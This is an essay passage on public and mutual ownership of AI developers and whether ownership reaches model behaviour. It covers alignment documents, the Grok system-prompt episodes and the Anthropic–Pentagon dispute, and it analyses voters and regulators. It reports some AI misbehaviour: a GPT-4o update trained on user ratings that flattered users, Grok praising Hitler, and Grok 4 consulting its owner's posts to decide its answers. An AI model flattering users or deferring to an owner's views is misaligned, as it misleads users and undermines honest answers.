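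Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley grew quickly after converting from building societies to shareholder-owned banks, and both needed government rescues in 2008. None of the British societies that converted is still an independent company. The Dunfermline society, which had stayed mutual, also collapsed in 2009 after lending heavily on commercial property.

Benjamin Esty of Harvard Business School found similar results in a broader study of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. Those with shareholders invested in riskier assets and had more variable profits than mutual ones, and associations that converted from mutual to shareholder ownership took more risk afterwards. Shareholders collect the gains when a gamble succeeds, while depositors or their government insurer bear much of the loss when it fails. Members of a mutual get little of the gain, so they have less reason to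 gamble. OpenAI's profit cap would have had much the same effect on its investors by limiting their gains.

Nationwide, the largest building society, stayed mutual after a close members' vote in 1998. It had already started requiring new members to agree to give any conversion windfall to charity, which removed their financial reason to vote for conversion. But members do not decide everything. In 2024, Nationwide bought the bank Virgin Money for about £2.9 billion without a member vote.

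### A mutual AI developer

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the leading AI labs should become not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership. They favour worker co-operatives in general, but because AI affects all of humanity and not just the employees of a few firms, they also see a strong case for national or international ownership. The example of Volkswagen supports their doubt about leaving control to the workers.

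In a mutual AI developer, each customer would be a member with one vote, however much they spent. An individual translator would have the same vote as a bank with 50,000 subscriptions, unless businesses had a separate organisation. Members would elect the directors, and any surplus would go into lower prices, safety work or the next model. A rule like Nationwide's, which makes new members give any windfall from a conversion to charity, would deter them from voting for a quick sale to investors.

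Hansmann's first condition is only partly met. Customers can switch between models fairly easily, which weakens the case for owning one. But like life insurance customers, they have trouble judging what they are being sold, because they cannot easily tell whether a model recommends a product because it is good or because the developer gets a commission. His second condition is less well met, since a student, a hospital and an advertising agency want different things from the same model. Members might also press for an earlier release, since most victims of the model's misuse would not be members.

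Raising capital is the hardest part of turning a frontier AI firm into a mutual. A mutual with 50 million members paying $20 a month would take in $12 billion a year. If it saved a quarter of that, it would need about 31 years to match the $94 billion that Anthropic raised in one public offering. Raising that sum directly from members would cost them $1,880 each, and buying out all of Anthropic's shareholders, at about $1.4 trillion, would cost them $28,000 each. Two big American life insurers, Metropolitan and Prudential, became mutuals by buying out their shareholders in the early twentieth century, but Prudential took nearly 30 years even with a steady, profitable business.

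The building society Nationwide raised money from investors without giving them control. In 2013, it sold £550 million of shares with capped annual payments, originally £15 on each £100, and each holder got one vote however much they owned. This cap suits a building society with predictable income. If an AI developer had a one in five chance of ever paying anything, an investor would need $500 back on each $100 to break even on average, which would take 33 years at $15 a year. The cap would have to be much higher, as it was at OpenAI, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment.

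Government lending is the most realistic way to fund a customer-owned developer, because it has worked before. A public wealth fund could lend as the government lent to the farmers' co-operatives, taking interest but no votes. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the developer failed. If it succeeded, they would get a fixed return and none of the enormous profits that make people want to own an AI firm.

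A smaller mutual would avoid most of these problems. A group of hospitals could own a company that adapts freely available models to read scans and write up notes. Its members would want much the same thing, and it would need millions of dollars instead of billions. Banks jointly owned the payment network Visa for decades, until it went public in 2008. But the hospitals' company would not train the most capable models, so its members would gain another choice of supplier but no control over the frontier firms.

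## Whether ownership reaches the behaviour of the models

An owner who wins control of a frontier AI firm still has to get its models to behave as she wants. The directors can order a more honest model, but that order has to pass through a written document, several kinds of training and a product team before it affects the answers users read. This makes it harder to check than a ferry company's order to run a winter service, since anyone on the quay can see whether the boat sails.

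### Who writes the target, and how it enters training

McMullan and Frazier found in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) that only OpenAI and Anthropic publish a stand-alone alignment target for use in training. Employees write both documents, which are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that anyone on its staff can propose changes, that dozens of people have contributed text, and that a group drawn from across the company approves each update. It mentions no role for the board. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but its constitution doesn't specify who must approve a change.

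A firm can change these documents substantially without involving its owners. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, such as honesty and minimising harm. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI kept its strictest rules but cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious. He objects that the company treated them as matters of style.

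A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, and its developer trains it towards an alignment target afterwards. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write practice conversations, draft answers that fit the constitution's values and rank possible answers, and later models learn from this material. The practical meaning of "ethical" therefore depends partly on how an existing model interprets the word. OpenAI trains models towards its own document and tests them against it, but admits that training can lag behind the text, can teach unintended behaviour and can't cover every situation.

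| Stage | What happens | Who decides | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment target | Staff write down how the model should behave | Staff from several departments | The text, at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Training data | People and models write and rank example answers | Research staff | Very little |
| Rewards | Training strengthens answers that score well, sometimes including users' ratings | Research and product staff | Very little |
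| System prompt | Standing instructions come before every conversation | Product staff | The text, at some firms |

OpenAI also deliberately avoids giving its models its mission as a goal. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that the models should instead follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank developers' instructions, and developers' instructions outrank users'. Otherwise, it argues, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone. A public owner could therefore give OpenAI a new purpose and see no change in ChatGPT until somebody turned that purpose into rules.

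Anthropic tries to give Claude values of its own. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when the request comes from Anthropic. This would constrain any owner, including a government, but only until the company wrote a new constitution and trained a new model on it.

A shareholder could act at several of these stages. One with enough votes could elect directors who would insist on approving the alignment target. A smaller shareholder could propose a change at Microsoft's or Amazon's annual meeting, or ask a Delaware court for records of how the company made a decision. No shareholder is publicly known to have changed a frontier firm's alignment target in any of these ways. In the AI proposals described earlier, shareholders mostly asked for reports.

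At Meta, journalists achieved more than shareholders. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal standards that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the standards. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The shareholder proposal on data protection and Meta's chatbots failed the following spring.

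### Grok and its owner

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions on the social network X. Elon Musk controls both companies and runs xAI, so there are few people between the owner and the model.

In February 2025 users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk has promoted, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt but didn't name the person responsible. It then started publishing Grok's prompts.

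Outsiders can compare Musk's complaints with later changes to those published prompts. In June he called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and said he was working on it. In early July xAI added instructions not to shy away from well-supported claims that were "politically incorrect", and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company removed the instruction about political incorrectness and apologised. It said that a code update, live for 16 hours, had made the bot copy the tone of extremist posts on X.

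xAI released a new version, Grok 4, the next day. When the software developer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do this and thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI similarly explained that, when asked for an opinion, the model reasoned that as an AI it had none and looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis.

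That September, The New York Times measured the overall effect by putting a standard set of political questions to Grok under its successive prompts. By 11 July the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. In one case, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic" answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates, one of Musk's concerns.

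This is good evidence that an owner can change a model's behaviour within a day. It is weaker evidence that Musk ordered any particular instruction, since xAI attributed the worst episodes to staff or code. The control was also imprecise. An instruction meant to make Grok less deferential to the media may have helped produce praise of Hitler, and Grok 4 consulted Musk's posts without being told to.

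Musk's power over Grok also comes from managing xAI. A public fund would have to work through directors, who meet a few times a year and cannot rewrite a system prompt overnight, so its influence would be slower but probably safer.

Governments also changed Grok's behaviour through outside pressure, without needing a share in the company. In January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children from ordinary photographs. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot, and X stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

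### States with a small stake, or none

Chinese authorities have bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of several internet companies. These "special management shares" carry rights that an ordinary 1% holder would not get. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, paid 2 million yuan (about $310,000) for 1% of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The buyer got one of the three board seats. The Financial Times later reported that this director had a say in strategy, investment and the choice of chief editor, as well as control of content. A similar deal at the social network Weibo included a veto over certain content decisions.

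The subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's Chinese video and news apps, and ByteDance said the deal did not affect TikTok. ByteDance also makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, but there is no public evidence that the state's director has changed Doubao's answers.

The Chinese state can influence what chatbots say without a seat on the developer's board. Since August 2023 its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", whoever owns them. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers must test a model on at least 500 questions that it should refuse to answer, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. To discourage blanket refusals, developers must also test 500 acceptable questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. In early 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, although the company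 belonged to its founder and his hedge fund.

The US government had less success with Anthropic in 2026, when it owned none of the company. In February the Defense Department demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never publicly given an American company, and the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued in California and Washington. Its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year.

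The early rulings were mixed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation and the president's order, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of new Pentagon contracts.

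The dispute was more about what customers may do with Claude than how Anthropic trains it. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, points out that the constitution played no part, because Anthropic writes it for its general models and does not necessarily train military versions on it. The limits were in a contract, and they did not keep Claude out of war. In March, the military was still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran, because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly.

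Reuters reported in March that some of Anthropic's investors were trying to calm its dispute with the government. This is one of the few known cases of shareholders pressing a frontier firm over the use of its models. The investors were worried about the company's business, so they pressed for compromise.

American law limits how much the government can shape a model's values through regulation. McMullan and Frazier argue that a law forcing an AI firm to forbid "wokeness" in its constitution would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because such documents express the values of the people who write them. Courts would be more likely to accept a law that made firms publish the documents, or rules about conduct that affect the text only incidentally. The government has more freedom as a customer, since it can decline to buy a model whose values it dislikes.

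A government that controlled a firm's board would face fewer obstacles. Suppose the Sanders bill had been law in February 2026, Congress had closed the gap over Anthropic's special shares, and the public's directors had a majority on the board. They could have voted to accept the Pentagon's terms, and no independent company would have been left to challenge those terms in court. But control might also bind the firm to the First Amendment. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that the amendment binds Amtrak, the passenger railway, because the government had created it by special law and kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. Congress did not create the AI firms, so the comparison is uncertain, but users might ask a court whether a publicly controlled chatbot could favour one political side.

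### What users reward and advertisers buy

Many models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and people like praise. In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for following the alignment target and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If training gives approval a weight of w and the target a weight of 1 − w, the frank answer's total is 0.9 − 0.5w and the flattering one's is 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.44. A firm could therefore change its model's behaviour by raising w, without changing its published alignment target.

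Something like this happened at OpenAI, which on 25 April 2025 released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that praised users' ideas and encouraged their worst impulses. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Frazier (2026), in *Interpreting Claude’s Constitution*, attributes the flattery to the system prompt. OpenAI mostly blamed training, saying that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Its Model Spec already included a rule against flattering users.

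A few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but users in small trials liked it, and OpenAI released it. The New York Times later reported that users in these trials were also more likely to come back every day. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT set a target in an October 2025 memo of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A nonprofit with a public mission controlled OpenAI when it released the flattering update, and OpenAI's profit caps were still in force. That control didn't prevent the problem, because the board didn't choose the training rewards. A public fund's directors would be in the same position unless they asked about measures such as daily use and the weight given to users' ratings. They could also require tests for flattery before each release. OpenAI said it had lacked such tests.

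Advertising gives a firm another reason to shape answers. Sam Altman called adverts a last resort in 2024, but in January 2026 OpenAI announced them for some ChatGPT users and promised that they would not influence answers. The Model Spec also commits OpenAI to optimising answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude would stay free of adverts.

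Users might not notice if a firm broke such a promise. In an experiment with 179 people, Brian Tang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a chatbot that worked product adverts into its answers. Participants struggled to detect the adverts and preferred the answers with hidden adverts.

Citizens who owned such a firm would have reason to object to adverts that steered its models' answers, but more as customers than as owners. If the adverts brought in an extra $10 billion of profit a year and a public fund owned half the firm, each American's share of that profit would be about $15. One bad recommendation could easily cost a user more than that. But users would probably never learn that a recommendation was bad, so the fund's managers would have to look for this harm on their behalf.

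### Asking the public directly

A firm can also ask people how its models should behave without giving them shares. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, to write principles for an AI. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more stress on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The researchers trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

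Abiri complains that Anthropic then published a long constitution in January 2026 that neither mentioned the experiment nor used its lessons. Abiri is right that it did not mention the experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic had added one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. That is a small result from 1,000 people's work, however, and Anthropic alone decided which principle to take.

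OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to questions on which people tend to disagree. A model then ranked the same answers by following the Model Spec. The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

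The participants hadn't read the Model Spec and judged each answer on its own, so they didn't weigh, for example, a more permissive rule on erotica against children's safety. OpenAI also didn't check its final wording with them. After an internal review, the company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because it feared that looser rules could help people manipulate others on a large scale. This may have been wise, but it means the public had only an advisory role.

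Anthropic's more recent efforts are broader and looser. Anthropic (2026) reports asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said more time for life outside work. The respondents were customers who chose to answer, so they don't represent everyone AI affects. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes meetings with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One conversation, about mentors who act as an outside conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a reminder of its ethical commitments. With the tool, Claude behaved badly much less often in several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause to use the tool.

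Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks better consultation cannot solve the main problem, which is that companies lack legitimate authority over the people their models affect. Publishing a constitution makes a company's intentions transparent, but he thinks only public institutions can supply that legitimacy. He would have the public help draft the constitutions, and suggests that public bodies might interpret them through concrete cases and that the law might require developers to train frontier models on them.

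Abiri's strongest example also creates a difficulty for him. In the Pentagon dispute, an elected government wanted fewer limits on surveillance and weapons, and a private company insisted on more. He anticipates this objection and argues that such questions belong to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics, and should not depend on one chief executive's courage. That is a good reason for Congress to write the limits into law. But it leaves open what Anthropic should do in the meantime, when the only public institution involved is the one demanding access.

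If Congress ordered private firms to adopt a publicly written text, his proposal would also run into the First Amendment problem that McMullan and Frazier describe. A public fund that appointed enough directors could do what a regulator might not be able to do. It could have the company commission a panel of randomly chosen citizens every two years, train its models on the panel's principles, and publish a reason for each principle it left out. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has committed itself to doing this. However, the panel would represent only the fund's owners, while about two-thirds of the people OpenAI consulted lived outside the United States.

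## How a public stake could change voters and regulators

A public stake gives citizens a financial reason to be less strict with AI firms, as in the earlier example about safety testing. Owning shares might also change citizens' politics and how strictly their government treats the firms.

### Two experiments with free shares

In 2015, about six weeks before a national election, Saumitra Jha of Stanford and Moses Shayo of the Hebrew University randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israelis from an online panel to receive an asset worth $50 or $100, according to *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust* (Jha, Shayo and Weiss). The other 309 received nothing. Some of the assets were Israeli shares, some were Palestinian shares and some were an index fund. Each week for up to seven weeks, recipients could trade up to a tenth of their holding. Anyone who didn't submit a decision,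 even just to hold, lost that tenth.

The Monkey Cage's *If you want Israelis to favor peace negotiations let them trade stocks* (2018) reports that, by the end, the people with assets were about five percentage points less likely to vote for Likud, the governing right-wing party, and four to six points more likely to vote for parties that wanted new peace talks. The difference remained a year later. People who had sold everything before election day changed their voting just as much as the others, so they were probably not voting to protect their holdings. Jha and Shayo think the participants had learned what the conflict costs the economy. The assets also made people about six points more likely to say that most people can be trusted, up from 24%, even when their shares had fallen.

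Shayo ran a similar experiment in England with the political scientist Yotam Margalit (Margalit and Shayo, 2021, *How financial markets shape social values and political views*). Their national sample had 2,700 adults, 60% of whom had never invested in shares. They gave 1,560 of them £50 each to invest over six weeks. One group traded shares in real companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce, a second traded with pretend money, and a third traded assets that followed the results of American sports teams.

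The group with real shares moved to the right on questions about inequality, personal responsibility and luck, by 11% to 14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also became less supportive of taxing and regulating markets, and about 7.5 points more likely to support letting people invest their national insurance savings in shares. Their views on unemployment benefits did not change. The pretend money had no detectable effect, and the effect of the sports assets was small enough to be chance. Most of the shift in the real-share group lasted a year, and it was larger among left-wing voters.

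Israeli participants moved left on peace and English participants moved right on regulation, but both groups seem to have given more weight to what is good for markets. Citizens who owned AI shares might therefore worry more about a catastrophe that would wreck the whole economy, and less about harms that a strict rule would prevent at the firms' expense. That is a guess, because neither experiment asked people about regulating the companies whose shares they held. Participants also checked prices every week, which someone who gets one payment a year from a federal fund would have much less reason to do.

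### Finnish phone customers and British share-buyers

A change in Finland in the 1990s gives a better idea of what happens outside an experiment. Three of seventeen customer-owned local phone companies became listed companies, and more than 400,000 customers got shares in place of their membership certificates. About 120,000 of them had never owned listed shares before. *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila, 2013) compared election results in those areas with results elsewhere, including in places with similar earlier voting trends. In the published version, the listings raised the right-of-centre vote by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

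These customers owned the same phone company before and after, so they had not suddenly become rich. They also had little to gain from lower taxes on shares, since a one-point cut was worth about 60 cents a year to each of them. Kaustia and colleagues suggest that owning shares drew people's attention to the economy and made them look at politics as investors. The data cover areas, so they can't show which people changed their votes. Membership of a mutual had not had the same effect as listed shares. If that holds for AI, a fund that citizens own in common would change their politics less than shares in their own accounts.

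Margaret Thatcher hoped for something like the Finnish result when her governments sold Britain's state companies. The number of individual shareholders rose from about three million in 1979 to more than eight million in 1987, according to UnHerd (2019). Many sold quickly. British Gas, which advertised its shares with the slogan "If you see Sid, tell him", had 4.4 million shareholders in early 1987 and just over 1.7 million by the mid-1990s. The Independent's *Why Sid could never win* found no evidence in the polls that these small shareholders had become more likely to vote Conservative.

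Academic work from the time is a little more favourable to Thatcher's theory. McAllister and Studlar (1989), in *Popular versus Elite Views of Privatization*, found that the Conservatives made modest gains from the sales. Saunders (1995), in *Privatization, Share Ownership and Voting*, noted that no more than 40% of voters ever supported the programme, but the evidence suggested that Labour lost votes because of it. All of this evidence is weaker than the Finnish evidence because people chose whether to buy shares, and those who did may already have leaned Conservative.

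### Alaska's yearly payment

Alaska has paid its citizens from a common fund for more than 40 years. Oil companies found a huge field on state land in 1968, and the state collected $900 million from the leases, about seven times its yearly budget. It spent it all before the oil started to flow. *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend* (Lester, 2025) describes how voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1976 that puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, its share of what companies extract, into a permanent fund.

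*The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Goldsmith, 2011) describes how the state set up the fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not the money paid in. A separate state corporation, with six trustees whom the governor appoints, invests the fund around the world. The corporation avoids investing in Alaska so that powerful people can't steer the money towards their own projects. It has no say in oil taxes or in how the state uses the earnings.

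Since 1982, residents have received part of those earnings in equal payments, regardless of age or wealth. To qualify, a person must have lived in Alaska for a year and intend to stay. Governor Jay Hammond had wanted to pay long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck that plan down.

The payment's popularity made it very hard, though not impossible, to cut. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for state government. In a 2017 survey that the Omidyar Network describes, 64% said they would rather raise state income taxes than end the payment, up from 29% in the 1980s. Goldsmith wrote in 2011 that no legislator would suggest cutting it, for fear of losing the next election and every one after. In 2016, with oil prices low, Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, to $1,022. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising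 to restore the full amount and pay back what people had missed. Since then, the legislature has mostly paid less than the old formula would have provided.

Alaskans' public stake in oil has not made them protective of oil companies. In a March 2025 poll, 61% of Alaska voters supported higher oil taxes to close a budget gap and 30% opposed them, according to Data for Progress' *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding*. Only 39% supported a sales tax, and even fewer supported an income tax.

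The design of the fund probably explains part of this. Alaskans are the oil companies' landlords, and a landlord can want a higher rent. The payment also hardly depends on any one year's drilling. Suppose a company pumped an extra 100,000 barrels a day from state land for a year, sold them at $70 and paid a royalty of one-eighth. The fund would get about $80 million. A 5% withdrawal from that would be $4 million a year, or about $7 for each of 600,000 recipients if the state used it all for the payments. Alaskans have a strong reason to want the industry to survive mostly because of the state budget. Oil money and savings paid for 89% of state spending in Goldsmith's figures, and oil money let the state abolish its income tax.

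Owning shares in AI firms would put Americans in a different position from Alaskans, because a higher tax on the firms would lower the value of the shares. The Sanders bill would be closer to Alaska's fund if it charged AI firms a yearly royalty and invested the money in other assets.

### How regulators treat public plants

Economists usually assume that a regulator faces a private company that wants profit and fears fines. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied what happens when another part of government owns the facility. They used federal records on 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18%) under the Clean Air Act, and on 4,277 water utilities (89%) under the Safe Drinking Water Act. Their comparisons adjusted for differences such as size, local poverty and state.

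| Public compared with similar private facilities | Difference | Could be chance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power plants and hospitals breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely | No |
| The same, for serious violations | 20% more likely | No |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | No |
| Missed or late water tests and reports | 29% more | No |
| Fines for plants and hospitals that broke the rules | 20% less likely | No |
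| Formal action against water utilities that broke the rules | 3% less likely | Yes |

The percentages are relative, and some of the gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules in a typical year, so 9% more means about one more facility in a hundred. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, the gap in clean air violations was no longer clear.

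They give two reasons for the pattern. A public utility's manager needs politicians to approve higher charges to pay for cleaner equipment, while a private company can more easily pass the cost on. Regulators also gain less by punishing a public body, because a fine takes money from the people they are supposed to protect, and the body may have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish. Congress then passed an exemption and the authority finished the dam.

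An AI firm with a public shareholder would still seek profit, and it could raise its prices without asking a city council, so the first reason mostly wouldn't apply. The second applies in part. If the public owned half a firm and a regulator fined it $1 billion, the fund would lose $500 million and the Treasury would gain $1 billion, so the public would gain $500 million overall. But the fund's managers would see only the loss, and so might any politician who had promised voters a payment from the fund.

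### States that sell cigarettes

Tobacco is a harder test, because a state that owns a cigarette company earns money from a product that its health ministry wants people to give up. Ethiopia's state tobacco enterprise was the country's only producer. The government signed the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty in 2004, and parliament took about a decade to ratify it. *Tobacco control and prevention efforts in Ethiopia* lists the state's ownership among the reasons for the delay. In 2017 the government sold its share to Japan Tobacco International for $1 billion, according to *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference*, and two years later Ethiopia passed one of Africa's strictest tobacco laws. This sequence fits the theory, though parliament ratified the treaty while the state was still an owner, and the industry kept trying to influence policy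 after the sale.

In Vietnam, the state owned most of the tobacco industry. Higashi, Khuong and colleagues (2011) found in *The development of Tobacco Harm Prevention Law in Vietnam* that the health, trade and finance ministries disagreed over a proposed tobacco law. Vietnam still passed one in 2012.

Bangladesh's stake in tobacco is closer to what people propose for AI, because the state owns only a minority stake in British American Tobacco's local company. Senior civil servants sat on its board while they helped run ministries that set policy for it, and the company paid them directors' fees. People interviewed for *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* linked these ties to the industry's favourable taxes. The interviews show what informed people suspected, but they don't prove that the ties changed the taxes.

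Comparisons across countries give less support to the suspicion. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compared 30 countries and found that industry interference in policy was not significantly higher where the state owned a tobacco company. One possible reason is that a monopoly has little need to advertise. Also, few of the countries had a state-owned tobacco company, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

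The tobacco cases suggest that public ownership slows regulation more often than it prevents it, and that a few officials with roles in both the company and its regulation can matter more than the size of the stake.

### Shares as insurance

Several critics think the AI firms have noticed this. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a state stake of 1%, 2% or 5% could be "political insurance" for a company, since giving up a small stake may cost it less than strict regulation or a break-up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, warns that a fund might simply protect the firms from regulation and competition. The firms may not want this insurance, however. OpenAI reportedly proposed giving the government 5%, but Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, points to a later report that Sam Altman had privately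 rejected the idea.

Giving away 5% of a firm is expensive insurance against a single rule. If a safety rule would cut the firm's value by a tenth but had less than an even chance of passing, its expected cost to the owners would be under 5%, so the gift would cost them more than it could save. The gift makes more sense as protection against a drastic law. If the owners thought there was a one in five chance that Congress would take half their shares, the gift would be worthwhile once it cut that chance to about one in ten. So the companies' most likely motive for offering 5% is to avoid a law like Sanders's.

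Whatever the companies intend, owning a stake in them might weaken the public's support for regulation. Suppose a safety rule permanently cut the value of all the AI firms covered by the Sanders bill by a tenth, and the fund paid out 5% of its value each year.

| Public stake | Yearly payment before the rule | Yearly payment after | Loss per person | Fall in the fund's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
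| 5% | $103 | $93 | $10 | $70 billion |
| 50% | $1,030 | $927 | $103 | $700 billion |

Few voters would change their minds over $10 a year, but with a 50% stake a family of four would lose about $410. Walker's cut in Alaska cost each person about $1,000 and became a central issue in the next election for governor. But AI share prices can easily move by a tenth in a few months without any new rule, so voters might not know what had caused a fall.

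A rule that saves lives could be worth far more than either loss. At the earlier figure of $13 million for a life saved, a citizen who lost $103 a year would still gain overall if the rule cut her yearly risk of dying by more than about one in 126,000. With a 5% stake, a cut of about one in 1.3 million would be enough. But she might notice the smaller payment and not the lower risk.

The government already has a financial interest in these firms, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. If a rule cost them $10 billion a year in taxable profit, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax. A 5% stake would add about $0.4 billion to the public's loss, and a 50% stake about $4 billion. A government that can regulate banks and airlines while it taxes them could probably regulate AI firms in which it held 5%, but a 50% stake would nearly triple its financial interest in their profits.

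Supporters of public ownership reply that people with money in a company pay attention to it, and there is some evidence for this. Kaustia and colleagues found signs that voter turnout rose in Finland where share ownership did. Goldsmith thinks the yearly payment gave Alaska's fund a group of defenders, and that politicians would have kept the fund much smaller without them. But Alaskans were defending the fund and their payment. For AI, the attention would need to be on how the firms test their models, and a yearly payment gives people no information about that.

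The stronger part of the reply is that a public stake could give the government leverage. Kalash wants any stake to be part of a bargain in which firms that use public computing power, energy or research money give something back, such as safety testing or cheap access for universities. But a government could demand these things without owning shares, as it does from other contractors. Cameron makes the same objection to Sanders, asking why anyone who wants to regulate AI companies would do it so indirectly. One answer is that Congress has found it hard to pass AI laws, and a shareholder with enough votes doesn't need to pass one. This holds for a 50% stake but not a 5% one.

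### Keeping the owner away from the regulator

The usual remedy is to give the two jobs to different people, as the United States did with offshore oil. Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service both collected the government's royalties from offshore drilling and enforced the safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded that April, killing 11 workers, the government split the agency into three. A presidential commission concluded that the agency's interest in revenue had come at the expense of safety.

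Kalash would build the same separation into an AI fund from the start. No ministry that regulates or buys AI would hold the shares. The fund would have few votes or none, and independent regulators and courts would enforce general laws against the firms. The public stake would not exempt a firm from competition law or liability for harm, or help it win contracts. Alaska shows that this can work. Some of its legislators took bribes over oil taxes, but the scandal did not spread to the permanent fund because the fund had no part in setting the taxes.

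Separating the fund from regulators has two limits. First, even if their officials are kept apart, Congress would both write the safety rules and spend the fund's income, and the voters who elect it would be the owners. Even an independent regulator needs Congress for its powers and budget. Second, a fund without shareholder votes can't push the firms towards caution. The Sanders bill lets its fund vote and puts its commission inside the Treasury Department, which also collects the firms' taxes. A voting fund could still be kept separate from regulators if it published its votes and its contacts with them, and if its commissioners were barred from rule-making. These measures would guard against the Bangladeshi problem, but not against a president who appoints both the commissioners and the regulators.

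### People outside the country

Sanders bases his case partly on the work of creators outside the United States, as Zuckerman notes, but his bill would pay only people in the country. If the fund divided its $350 billion a year among the world's 8.2 billion people, each would get about $43. An American would get that instead of $1,030, while for someone in Malawi it would be several weeks' income. None of the American proposals in 2026 would divide the money worldwide.

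A public stake could also make the owning country more hostile to other countries' regulation. If the European Union passed a safety rule that cut the firms' value by a tenth, each American would lose $103 a year from the 50% stake, the same as if Congress had passed the rule. An American president would have a popular reason to threaten tariffs until Europe dropped the rule. Trump already threatened tariffs in 2025 against countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies, when the public's only stake in those companies was through ordinary investments.

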